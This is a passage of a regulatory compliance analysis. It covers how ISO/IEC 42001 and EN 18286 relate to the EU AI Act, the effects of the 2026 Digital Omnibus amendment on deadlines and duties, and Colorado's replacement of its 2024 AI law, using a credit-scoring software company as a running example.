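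The documents also govern different things, so an organisation-wide policy on data quality does not automatically fulfil the duty under Article 10 to examine the data behind one model. Dhiman proposes keeping two records for such work, an organisational control and a system-specific result. A sound mapping is therefore many-to-many instead of one pair per row.

Under the Act, what counts as risk depends on its list of uses. In Dhiman's reading, the standard instead treats risk as a quantity that belongs to the organisation, which should keep reducing it.

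Of these three, legal status is the least permanent. A document's scope and its concept of risk are built into it, but a European Commission decision can change a technical standard's legal status in a day, as happened to a different standard in October 2026.

### How EN 18286 gained its legal effect

ISO/IEC 42001 was never a likely candidate for harmonisation under the EU AI Act. It came out in December 2023, before lawmakers had settled the Act's final text. In May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, indicated that the standard was not fully aligned with that text, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith's newsletter post on the European draft. The standard therefore stayed outside the harmonisation work. CEN adopted it as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, but this did not change its position, because "EN" means only that European bodies have approved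 a text.

The work went instead to JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC had set up in June 2021. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), where "pr" marks a draft, is dated October 2025 and defines management system terms and AI Act terms in separate groups. According to the European Commission's *Standardisation of the AI Act* page, the public enquiry, when national standards bodies and other interested parties comment, started on 30 October 2025.

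A draft European standard normally goes through an enquiry and then a formal vote. To speed up the AI Act standards, CEN and CENELEC decided that drafts could skip the vote if the enquiry went well, which they called an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee will begin preparing immediately after publication. This matters to anyone keeping a mapping because a standard published this way has known objections and a successor already in preparation, so its first edition may not last long.

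Prickett, in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, told compliance managers to expect a final text by the end of 2026. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July, and it became applicable on 14 October, after Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal. The Commission's announcement followed on 19 October.

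| Date | Event | Status a mapping should have shown |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens | Draft, no presumption |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | Adopted, no presumption |
| 23 July 2026 | BSI announces the British edition | Available to buy, no presumption |
| 14 October 2026 | Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 takes effect | Cited, presumption for what the standard covers |

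Several official notices described later steps in this sequence as already complete. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), dated 23 July, described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" almost twelve weeks before it provided that presumption. A week later, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* called it the first harmonised European standard for the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* was more exact, stating that the Commission was expected to publish the reference "later in 2026".

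Dhiman's article, from August 2026, treats the harmonised standards as still to come and says that certification and legal conformity remain distinct until they arrive. This careful statement matched the Official Journal in August and September but was out of date by the middle of October. BSI's sentence, by contrast, was wrong in July and later became roughly true. A company that copied either sentence into its records could not have told from the wording alone whether it was correct. A date and a reference to the citing decision would have settled the question in both cases.

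Dhiman's main conclusion still holds. The Commission cited EN 18286, not ISO/IEC 42001, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same legal effect after 14 October as before.

### What the presumption covers

EN 18286 supports Article 17, and its presumption goes no further than that article. BSI's phrase "conformity with the EU AI Act" is therefore too broad even now. The presumption does not reach:

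- Articles 9 to 15, the requirements for the high-risk system itself
- Article 43, under which the provider must carry out a conformity assessment
- the actual conduct of monitoring and incident reporting under Articles 72 and 73
- the duties of deployers, such as the banks that use the credit-scoring model

Article 17 requires the provider to have the monitoring system and incident-reporting procedure covered by Articles 72 and 73. Following the standard can support a presumption that the software company has set these up properly, but it cannot show that the company reported a particular incident on time.

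Article 9 causes similar confusion, because the quality management system must include the risk management system that Article 9 describes. A presumption of conformity for the whole system does not extend to that part, because Article 9 has its own detailed requirements and the committee is writing a different standard for them. EN 18286 can help to show that the company's procedures include risk management, but not that the company has properly identified and reduced the credit-scoring model's risks.

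The legal wording also leaves some doubt about whether the presumption of conformity can extend to Article 17. The European Commission's standardisation request for the Act describes the presumption under Article 40 as belonging to high-risk systems and covering Articles 9 to 15. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's own scientists, likewise says that AI systems developed in accordance with the standards will receive the presumption. Article 17 falls outside that range and places a duty on the provider rather than setting a requirement for the system. This may be why adamleonsmith wrote only that the draft would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17.

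The software company's row for EN 18286 should record the scope of the presumption by citing the implementing decision by number and then the standard's Annex ZA, which relates the standard's clauses to the Act. If the company follows only some clauses, it should list them, because the presumption can attach to parts of a standard. It should also compare the annex with the current Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 between those dates, from a draft circulated for comment the previous autumn, so any article number in the standard could predate the amendment.

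The high-risk duties apply to the credit-scoring model only from 2 December 2027, so the company has time to choose a standard before it has to show that it complies.

### The drafts still in progress

EN 18286 was the first standard to gain this status, and the rest of the set is unfinished. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official portal for standards and quality, keeps a list of JTC 21's major projects that already shows EN 18286:2026 as published. The same list still has the following under development:

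- prEN 18228, on AI risk management
- prEN 18229-1, the first part of a framework for AI trustworthiness
- a technical report with a checklist for managing AI risks
- prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, an overview of how the AI Act standards fit together

The wider programme also includes data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and logging, according to the Commission and CEN-CENELEC.

For the software company, prEN 18228 matters most because it covers the requirement that an ISO/IEC 42001 risk assessment is most likely to be wrongly assumed to meet. While it remains a draft, the company can use it to prepare but gains no presumption of conformity from it. The company's mapping should have two rows, one for Article 17 with a cited standard and one for Article 9 without, because a single row reading "quality and risk management: EN 18286" would hide the lack of a cited standard for Article 9.

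The overview report could become the most useful of these documents for mapping, and also the easiest to misuse. It will explain how the harmonised standards relate to one another and to the Act, and it comes from the committee that wrote them. But StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards* states that the report contains neither guidance nor requirements and will not lead to a presumption of conformity. A company can therefore use the report to find the right standard, but cannot comply with the report itself.

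The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness from the organisations that develop these standards. The fast track strengthens the case for openness. If a draft can skip its formal vote, the enquiry may be the last formal stage at which a national body can object, and outsiders have good reason to want to know which objections the committee put off until the next version.

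### Why the overlap figures disagree

Companies deciding whether to seek certification often want to know what percentage of the Act it covers. A paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that ISO/IEC 42001 provides 70 to 80% of the foundation. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, counts nine system-level controls that the two share, which make up 31% of one set of controls and 8% of the other. These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

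Modulos's two percentages describe the same nine controls, which make up 31% of one set and about 8% of the other. The smaller set therefore has 29 controls and the larger has between 106 and 120, roughly four times as many. The nine are also 6 or 7% of all the distinct controls in the two sets combined. All three percentages are correct, but a company that hears only one of them could plan for far too much work or far too little.

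Modulos's nine controls are system-level, meaning they apply to one model at a time. ISO/IEC 42001 is mostly about the organisation, so a system-level count leaves out much of what it shares with Article 17, such as assigning responsibilities and keeping records. A figure for the "foundation" presumably consists largely of that shared organisational work. Such a figure is hard to check because a foundation has no fixed number of parts. A company might have 80% of the foundation and none of the system-specific evidence that an authority would ask to see.

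The unit counted can change the overlap figure even more than the denominator. Article 17(1) is convenient for testing this because its thirteen elements are lettered. ISO/IEC 42001 has a clause or control on the subject of twelve of them, all except the plan for applying technical specifications and harmonised standards, so the overlap by topic is 92%.

A stricter count would include only the elements that a certified company could meet without adding anything specific to the Act. Design control, development quality, testing and record-keeping might qualify, which would make four of thirteen, or 31%. This matches Modulos's figure only by coincidence. Counting whole articles gives 0%, because the certificate doesn't fully satisfy any of the eight (Articles 9 to 15 and 17).

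Another assessor might count an element or two differently, but the spread would remain. It comes from decisions about what to count and when to call it covered, which are made before anyone looks at a company. The percentages also don't measure the work involved. Incident reporting is one element in thirteen whether the procedure takes an afternoon to write or a year to make reliable, and a company missing only that element would score 92% but have no reporting procedure to follow when an incident happens. A list of the missing elements, with an owner and a date for each, would be more useful to the software company than any of these figures.

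### When certification is still worth having

There is a good case for using ISO/IEC 42001 as preparation, as long as nobody presents the certificate as proof of compliance. A company can build its Article 17 quality management system on any basis. EN 18286 is also voluntary, and a provider that doesn't follow it loses only the presumption of conformity.

Much of the daily work is the same. Dhiman finds risk management, documentation and human oversight in all three instruments, along with growing attention to suppliers and other third parties. A company that has passed an ISO audit has people assigned to these jobs, keeps records of what they do and is used to correcting faults that an auditor finds. A company starting from nothing would need to build those habits for Article 17, which would probably take longer than writing a missing procedure.

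ISO certification also brings in an outside auditor, which is an underrated advantage. The provider of a credit-scoring model assesses itself under the Act, so an ISO audit may be the only time before release that an independent person checks whether the company follows its own procedures. The audit will not catch a missed legal duty, but it may well reveal that nobody has run a documented bias test for months.

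Dhiman suggests an order of work: set up the ISO management system as the container, use the NIST functions as the method for handling risk, and treat the Act's duties as the floor below which nothing may fall. A certified software company that followed this advice would still have to add several things before December 2027:

- a compliance strategy that includes the conformity assessment and says how the company handles changes to the model
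- a risk management system for the credit-scoring model that meets Article 9
- a monitoring plan for the model after release
- a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the right authority on time
- arrangements for dealing with authorities and other parties
- a record of which harmonised standards it applies, and how it meets the requirements they leave uncovered

This sequence suits a company that already holds the certificate, or whose customers outside the EU ask for one. A company that sells only in Europe and has no certificate would do better to begin with EN 18286, which covers the article the company has to meet and comes with the presumption, and to consider ISO/IEC 42001 later if a customer wants it.

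## The 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. It also reworded other duties and added new prohibitions. A company could get its mapping wrong by updating it too late, or by updating it too early from the proposal, which had been public for eight months and differed from the final law.

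### From proposal to applicable law

A proposed amendment does not change the law until Parliament and the Council adopt it, the Official Journal publishes it and its date of entry into force arrives. Even then, some duties may apply only from a later date. For example, the AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its high-risk requirements still do not apply. Before the amendment, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as toys and lifts.

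The European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. Once the Commission decided that enough standards, guidelines or other support existed, the duties would apply six months later for Annex III uses and twelve months later for Annex I products. Digital Policy Alert gives the latest start dates the proposal allowed as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A decision on 1 March 2027 would have started the credit-scoring duties, which fall under Annex III, on 1 September 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have been too late to bring them forward from 2 December 2027.

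Two days after the proposal, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) described it as a delay of at most 16 months. A compliance manager who shortened this to "delayed by 16 months" would have been wrong, because 16 months was the maximum and the proposal was not yet law.

The final law dropped the link to standards and made the two outer dates fixed. The table follows the software company's credit-scoring model through the process. Its chronology comes from Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a page from the European Parliament's research service, and its dates come from the European Union's official text.

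| Date | Event | High-risk duties apply from | Note the mapping should have carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission publishes its proposal | 2 August 2026 | Proposed delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| 13 and 26 March 2026 | Council and Parliament settle their negotiating positions | 2 August 2026 | Negotiations to follow |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | 2 August 2026 | Agreed, votes still to come |
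| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament, then the Council, approve the text | 2 August 2026 | Adopted, not yet published |
| 24 July 2026 | Official Journal publishes the regulation | 2 August 2026 | New date takes legal effect on 27 July |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation enters into force | 2 December 2027 | Amended |

The third column changes only in the last row. Both institutions had approved the text by July, so the company could reasonably have rescheduled some work then. But that would have been a planning decision, which belongs in the notes with the name of whoever made it. If publication had been delayed by two weeks, the original duties would have started to apply.

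The proposal was also an unreliable guide to the final content. A company that rewrote its mapping in November 2025 to match it would have had to reverse or add several entries:

- The proposal moved the duty to promote AI literacy from companies to the Commission and member states. The final law leaves a weaker duty on companies.
- The proposal stopped requiring providers to register systems that fall in a high-risk area but that they judge not to be high-risk. The final law keeps registration and shortens the form.
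- The proposal gave existing generative systems until 2 February 2027 to mark their output as AI-generated. The final law gave them until 2 December 2026.
- The proposal contained no new prohibited practices. The final law has two.

The literacy mistake would have mattered immediately, because that duty had applied since February 2025 and never lapsed.

### What changed and what stayed the same

Osborne Clarke's redline prints the whole Act with additions in green and deletions in red, which makes it quicker to use than the amending regulation's list of replacements. But pasting Article 4 into a plain spreadsheet cell removes the colours, leaving the new and old versions of the duty one after the other. The table below sorts eleven obligations using the redline and the official text.

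| Group | Obligation | Change | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date changed | Articles 9 and 12 to 14, for Annex III uses | Same text, 16 months later | 2 December 2027 |
| Date changed | Articles 9 and 12 to 14, for AI in Annex I products | Same text, 12 months later | 2 August 2028 |
| Date changed | Article 50(2), marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Same text, four months later | 2 December 2026 |
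| Wording or scope changed | Article 4, AI literacy | Companies must support literacy, not ensure a sufficient level | 2 February 2025; new wording from 27 July 2026 |
| Wording or scope changed | Article 5, prohibited practices | Two added | 2 December 2026 for the additions |
| Wording or scope changed | Article 4a, sensitive data for bias detection | Replaces Article 10(5) and covers more companies and systems | 27 July 2026 |
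| Wording or scope changed | Article 11, technical documentation | More companies may use a simplified form | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Wording or scope changed | Article 75, supervision by the AI Office | More systems and detailed powers | 2 August 2026 |
| Untouched | Article 5, the older prohibitions | None | 2 February 2025 |
| Untouched | Articles 53 and 55, duties for general-purpose models | None | 2 August 2025 |
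| Untouched | Article 50, chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels | None | 2 August 2026 |

The change to AI literacy affects the evidence a company needs more than it affects the control. Under the old wording, providers and deployers had to ensure "to their best extent" that staff had a sufficient level of literacy, so test scores would have been useful evidence. Under the new article, they need not guarantee any particular level. A training course and a record of who took it now fit the requirement better than a pass rate, though the course must still suit the staff's experience and the people affected by the system.

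The new prohibitions cover AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it designed the system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists data cleaning, refusal training and content filters as examples of safeguards. A company selling an image generator can therefore link its existing controls to the new rule, but must show that they work against foreseeable misuse. Deployers are liable only if they use a system for the banned purpose.

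These prohibitions also show how a mapping can go out of date when no document has changed. Their correct status was "adopted, not yet applicable" until 2 December 2026, when they began to apply. If the mapping stores that date instead of only the word "future", nobody has to remember to edit the entry.

Article 10(5), the old permission to use sensitive data for bias detection, was deleted six days before it was due to apply. Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, so the software company can use data on ethnic origin now to prepare for 2027, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The company must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected.

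Article 4a extends the same permission to deployers, such as the banks, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. It does not require them to run a bias test. Listing the article in a mapping as a testing requirement for every system would add a duty that is not in the law. Leaving out the article's conditions would be a worse mistake.

The amendment opens the simplified documentation form, previously limited to small and medium-sized enterprises, to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. If the software company has 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million, it can use the form once the Commission has produced it. Its maximum fine for breaching most provider duties also falls from €15 million to €3 million, because the ceiling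 for a company of that size is now the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, rather than the higher. If the company outgrows the category, its documentation row will be wrong even though the law hasn't changed, so the row should record the company's size and when someone last checked it.

The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising two kinds of AI system. The first is a system built on a general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many purposes, such as a large language model) when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second is a system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first kind has exceptions, including Annex I products and some systems that financial institutions provide. The Office can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems and impose fines.

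### Effects outside the amended articles

Comparing the old and new text of each mapped article would miss some of these changes. For example, Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, is unchanged, but a new paragraph in Article 75 requires reports about high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office to go to that Office instead of a national authority. If the software company rebuilt its scoring tool on a language model from a sister company, its incident procedure, which cites Article 73, could name the wrong recipient.

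Article 9, on risk management, contains no date. Article 113 sets the dates for the whole Act, so a single edit there made the deadline wrong in every mapping row that listed one for high-risk systems.

It is less clear when the duty to monitor systems after release begins. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* notes that the proposed delay covered only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The final law has the same limit. Article 72, which requires the monitoring, is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading of Article 113 it has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers would then have to monitor systems under a high-risk category that does not yet apply.

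Article 111(2) probably resolves this. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the new start date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. A scoring model on sale today is such a system, so its provider has no Article 72 duty yet. The mapping should cite Article 111(2) alongside Article 113, because someone who checked only Article 113 would reach the opposite conclusion.

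Article 111(2) also means that 2 December 2027 is not the right date for every model. According to the regulation's preamble, once a provider has lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market, later units are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. The company's row therefore needs the date of first sale and a description of the design at that time. Without them, nobody could later show whether a retrained model was a continuation of the old one or a significant change.

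Law firm summaries help locate these provisions but can introduce mistakes. Cooley says the deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities will use has moved from 2026 to 2 August 2030. Osborne Clarke's redline shows no earlier date in the sentence that sets this deadline, only a change to the cut-off date in the sentence before it. The 2030 deadline also appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market, so it is risky to read it as an extension for new ones. Cooley also lists AI literacy among the things that "have not changed", which is correct for the start date. However, the duty itself was reworded, as the article explains elsewhere, and a company that read only the list would leave the old duty in its mapping.

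### A record with two dates

The software company links one control, the examination of its data sets for bias, to Article 10(2)(f) and (g). The head of model validation owns the control, and the evidence is a signed examination report. The company's record of the legal deadline needs one date for when the rule applies and another for when the company learned of it. It might look like this:

| Learned on | Legal basis | Applies from | Note |
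|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2024 | AI Act as published on 12 July 2024 | 2 August 2026 | Examination to finish by June 2026 |
| 24 November 2025 | AI Act as published on 12 July 2024 | 2 August 2026 | Commission has proposed a delay; work continues |
| 30 July 2026 | AI Act as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force from 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | June report kept; repeat if the data or design changes |

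Staff add a line whenever the company learns something and never edit old lines. Database designers call this kind of record bitemporal because it shows both what was true and what the company knew at any given time.

On 28 July 2026 the law set the start date at 2 December 2027, but the company still believed it was 2 August 2026, because nobody there read the amendment until 30 July. An auditor can reconstruct both the legal start date and the company's belief from the table. The delay did no harm in this case, since the company was preparing for a deadline earlier than the real one.

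Learning late about a prohibition would be more serious. If the maker of an image generator did not discover the new ban until 10 January 2027, its record would show that the ban had applied for 39 days with no control linked to it. The company might be reluctant to show that record to an authority, but its staff would know which period to investigate first.

Many mappings have a single "current" column, which staff overwrite. After 30 July, the software company's cell would contain only "2 December 2027". So would the cell of a competitor that had abandoned its own data examination on 20 November 2025, the day after the proposal, when the law in force gave it less than nine months to finish. An auditor reading the two tables in 2028 would think the competitor had been prudent and the software company had rushed for no reason, although only the competitor had disregarded the law at the time.

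A spreadsheet's version history, if the company kept it, might recover the old cells, but it would not reliably show whether a date changed because of a new law or because somebody corrected an error. For example, Orrick gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for a Commission act limiting the overlap between the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. The deadline in the official text is 2 August 2027. A lift manufacturer that copied Orrick's date and corrected it two weeks later would have two lines with different deadlines but the same legal basis, so a reader could see that the company had fixed a mistake and the law had not changed.

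### The arguments over the delay

According to the regulation's preamble, the duties were postponed because standards, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements were late, and applying the duties on time would therefore have cost companies more than lawmakers had expected. Cooley adds that companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks.

The facts support this argument. On 2 August 2026 the Official Journal had not cited any harmonised standard for the Act, and EN 18286 followed only in October. Companies therefore lacked the presumption of conformity and a shared understanding of how much work was enough, which is a real problem for a company facing a fine of millions of euros. But a provider can still examine its data sets for bias and meet Article 10 without a harmonised standard.

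There is less evidence on costs. The Commission initially estimated that the proposal would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million, but this estimate covers the whole package, so it does not show how much the delay alone would save. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That argument is hard to accept for the start date, because lawmakers could have chosen a shorter delay or postponed only the duties that most depended on standards, and an assessment could have compared the effects.

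The main objection to the postponement is that people subject to decisions by high-risk systems must wait longer for protection. The Commission partly accepted this. In a reply to the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, it wrote that the postponement had to be "clearly limited in time" so that the rules would not stay inapplicable indefinitely (European Commission, 2026). In the meantime, data protection law still covers loan applicants, and discrimination that was unlawful before the amendment remains unlawful. But applicants do not yet have the protection of the Act's specific requirements on data quality, logging and human oversight.

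For some systems the delay could be much longer than 16 months. A credit-scoring model first sold in January 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the start under the original Act. The amended Act exempts it until its design changes significantly, which may never happen. The 2030 deadline would apply only if the model were intended for public authorities. The lack of standards can justify giving such a model until December 2027 to comply, but it is a poor reason to exempt the model after that. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties and still kept the original cut-off for exemptions.

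The delay is also unfair to companies that prepared early. The software company paid for its data examination in the first half of 2026, while its competitor did not and faces the same deadline. The company may have to repeat some of that work if the final standard on data quality requires different tests. It still benefits from having found problems in its data sooner and having a report to show banks. But if the competitor comes out ahead by waiting, other companies will have a reason to wait when the next deadline approaches.

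Fixed dates reduce that temptation more than the Commission's original mechanism would have, because a late standard will not automatically postpone the start. They also leave companies with a risk that the proposal would have reduced. The preamble says the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in good time, but if the standards on risk management and data quality are still drafts on 2 December 2027, providers will have to comply without them unless lawmakers amend the Act again.

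## American state laws and a NIST framework under revision

Colorado postponed its AI law, as the EU did, and then replaced it. The first version, signed on 17 May 2024, tied two provisions to the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, mentions neither document. A company that built its Colorado mapping around those references has several controls that no longer correspond to any requirement in the state's AI law, though it may have good reasons to keep them.

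### How the first law used NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people's loans, jobs, housing and similar matters. It divided duties between developers, who build these systems, and deployers, who use them. If a bank uses the credit-scoring model from the earlier example to lend in Colorado, the software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer.

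A deployer had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable given its size, its systems, its data and an outside framework. The framework could be ISO/IEC 42001, the "latest version" of NIST's framework, or another recognised one at least as strict as the Act.

The Act also gave companies a defence if the state attorney general sued them. To use it, a company had to discover and cure its violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise comply with both the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. It could rely on a different framework only if the attorney general had designated that framework or it was at least as strict as the Act.

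The programme provision joined the two documents with "or", but the defence joined them with "and". A deployer that followed only the NIST framework could therefore have cited it in support of its programme but could not have used the pair as a defence. The Colorado General Assembly's own summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes the defence as requiring compliance with "a" recognised framework, so a mapping based on the summary would have treated one document as enough.

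Proving compliance with the NIST framework would also have been awkward. The company had the burden of proof, but NIST lets users choose which categories to apply, so there is no agreed threshold for compliance.

### A law that never quite started

The Colorado AI Act's main duties were to begin on 1 February 2026. Lawmakers could not agree on amendments in a 2025 special session, so they moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). The AI company xAI then challenged the law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice intervened in support. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* reports that a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the law on 27 April. Lawmakers introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

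Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) concludes that the 2024 Act will not take effect, but the wording of the replacement leaves some doubt. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals the old provisions only from 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the old duties began on 30 June 2026 and last until the end of the year.

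The practical risk from this gap looks small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* quotes the court order, which bars the attorney general from acting on any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers replacement laws, so a late ruling could delay enforcement of the new Act too. For the second half of 2026, "enforcement barred by court order" is a safer mapping entry than "never in force".

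On 8 June, 25 days after the governor signed the replacement, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) announced the country's "first real" AI enforcement deadline. The date had some basis in the statute, but the court had blocked enforcement six weeks earlier. The legislature's summary of the 2024 Act lists 17 May 2024 as its effective date and 1 February 2026 as the start of its duties. Both dates were correct when the governor signed the 2024 Act, but someone who copied either into a "start date" column would have had the wrong deadline.

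### The two laws duty by duty

The 2026 Act applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially influences decisions in areas including lending, employment, housing, insurance and education. It removes most of the internal governance duties and keeps the duties towards consumers in a different form.

| Control | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required of developers and deployers | Dropped |
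| Deployer's risk management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Deployer's impact assessment | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial change | Dropped |
| Deployer's review for discrimination | Yearly | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Public website statement | Required of developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Included testing, data governance and foreseeable risks | Kept, but limited to uses, data categories, known limits and instructions |
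| Developer's notice of material updates | No separate notice to deployers | New, within a reasonable time |
| Notice before a decision | Normally direct to the consumer | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Main reasons and the system's contribution | Kept, with a description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Required | Kept, but excludes opinions, predictions and scores |
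| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | Kept, if commercially reasonable, with a defined standard |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after final use | Changed to proof of compliance, for at least three years |

The new law also drops the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. A company with a chatbot should check House Bill 26-1263, a separate Colorado law on conversational AI, before deleting the row for that duty from its mapping.

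The shorter list of duties will mean more work for some companies. A bank complied automatically with the 2024 Act if its regulator examined it under AI rules that were at least as strict and that required it to audit for discrimination. The 2026 Act has no such exemption, so the bank in the example may have to add rows. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an article for the privacy association IAPP, notes that the new law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. The 2024 Act excused some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its programme and assessment duties.

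Federal law already requires lenders to explain adverse credit decisions, and the 2026 Act accepts that notice if it also meets the Colorado requirements. A bank can therefore send one letter, but a letter that lists only a low income and a short credit history would also need to explain the model's role and the applicant's rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary wrongly attributes the federal notice to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The statute refers to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a bank that relied on the summary would check employment law instead of lending law.

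Compliance is much easier for insurers. The Act treats them as compliant in their insurance business if they are *subject to* Colorado's insurance law on algorithms, without requiring them to show that they follow it. A mapping should describe this as an exemption, because an "equal" link between the two laws would imply that their requirements match.

### Why keep controls that the law no longer requires

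The software company's bias test mapped clearly to the 2024 Act, which required developers to document how they had evaluated a system for discrimination before selling it. The 2026 Act requires them to disclose only *known* limitations and risks. Taken alone, this requirement gives a company a reason not to test, because it cannot disclose a problem it has never found.

If a rejected applicant sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to their relative responsibility. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other, and complying with the AI law is not a defence. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that companies may therefore keep the testing and governance that the legislature no longer requires, to show that they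 took reasonable care.

This argument is convincing for the bias test. If the software company found a gap in approval rates and warned the bank, a dated report showing this would help the company argue that the bank was more at fault for using the model unchanged. The report could also hurt the company if it sold the model without a warning. A yearly impact assessment that repeats the same text for each model would be much less useful in court.

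Goodwin's summary overstates the Act by saying that it rules out joint and several liability, under which a claimant can recover the whole sum from one defendant. The Act does not create this liability, but it leaves existing law unchanged. A company that relied on the summary could underestimate its exposure.

The bias test also maps to the EU AI Act and NIST's Measure 2.11, and the bank may need a risk assessment under the Colorado Privacy Act. The software company should keep the test but end its link to the 2024 Act, recording the date and reason. If its library tied each control to only one law, the repeal would make the test look unnecessary. The company can also note that it chose to keep the test in Colorado, so that staff do not later think the state's AI law requires it.

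### Draft rules and a shared name

The attorney general must adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. An interim draft appeared on 6 October 2026, and a public hearing followed on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) objected to several provisions on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

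The draft presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if a decision-maker reviewed its output about a person and the outcome was consistent with that output. Suppose a loan officer at the bank reads a low score, studies the whole application and refuses the loan for independent reasons. The presumption would apply, although the bank could rebut it with evidence of the officer's own review. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools. That is a fair criticism of the presumption as a starting point, but without some presumption, a bank could claim after every refusal that its staff would have reached the same decision anyway. If the rule survives, the bank will need notes the officer made at the time of the decision.

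Crenshaw is less convincing on human review, and writes that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The Act's definition also requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the system's output and have enough information to understand it. The bank could meet Crenshaw's description with a trained manager who approves every score in ten seconds, but that would not meet the Act.

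The draft also separates two rights that companies often handle with one control. An applicant could ask to see the score the model produced but could not demand its correction, because the Act excludes scores from the right to correction. If the bank used a single "access and correction requests" procedure for both rights without noting this exclusion, it might refuse to disclose scores or promise to change them.

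The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them. The attorney general has offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. A bank that waits for final text may have only days to write its notices, so it makes sense to prepare from the draft and label the work provisional.

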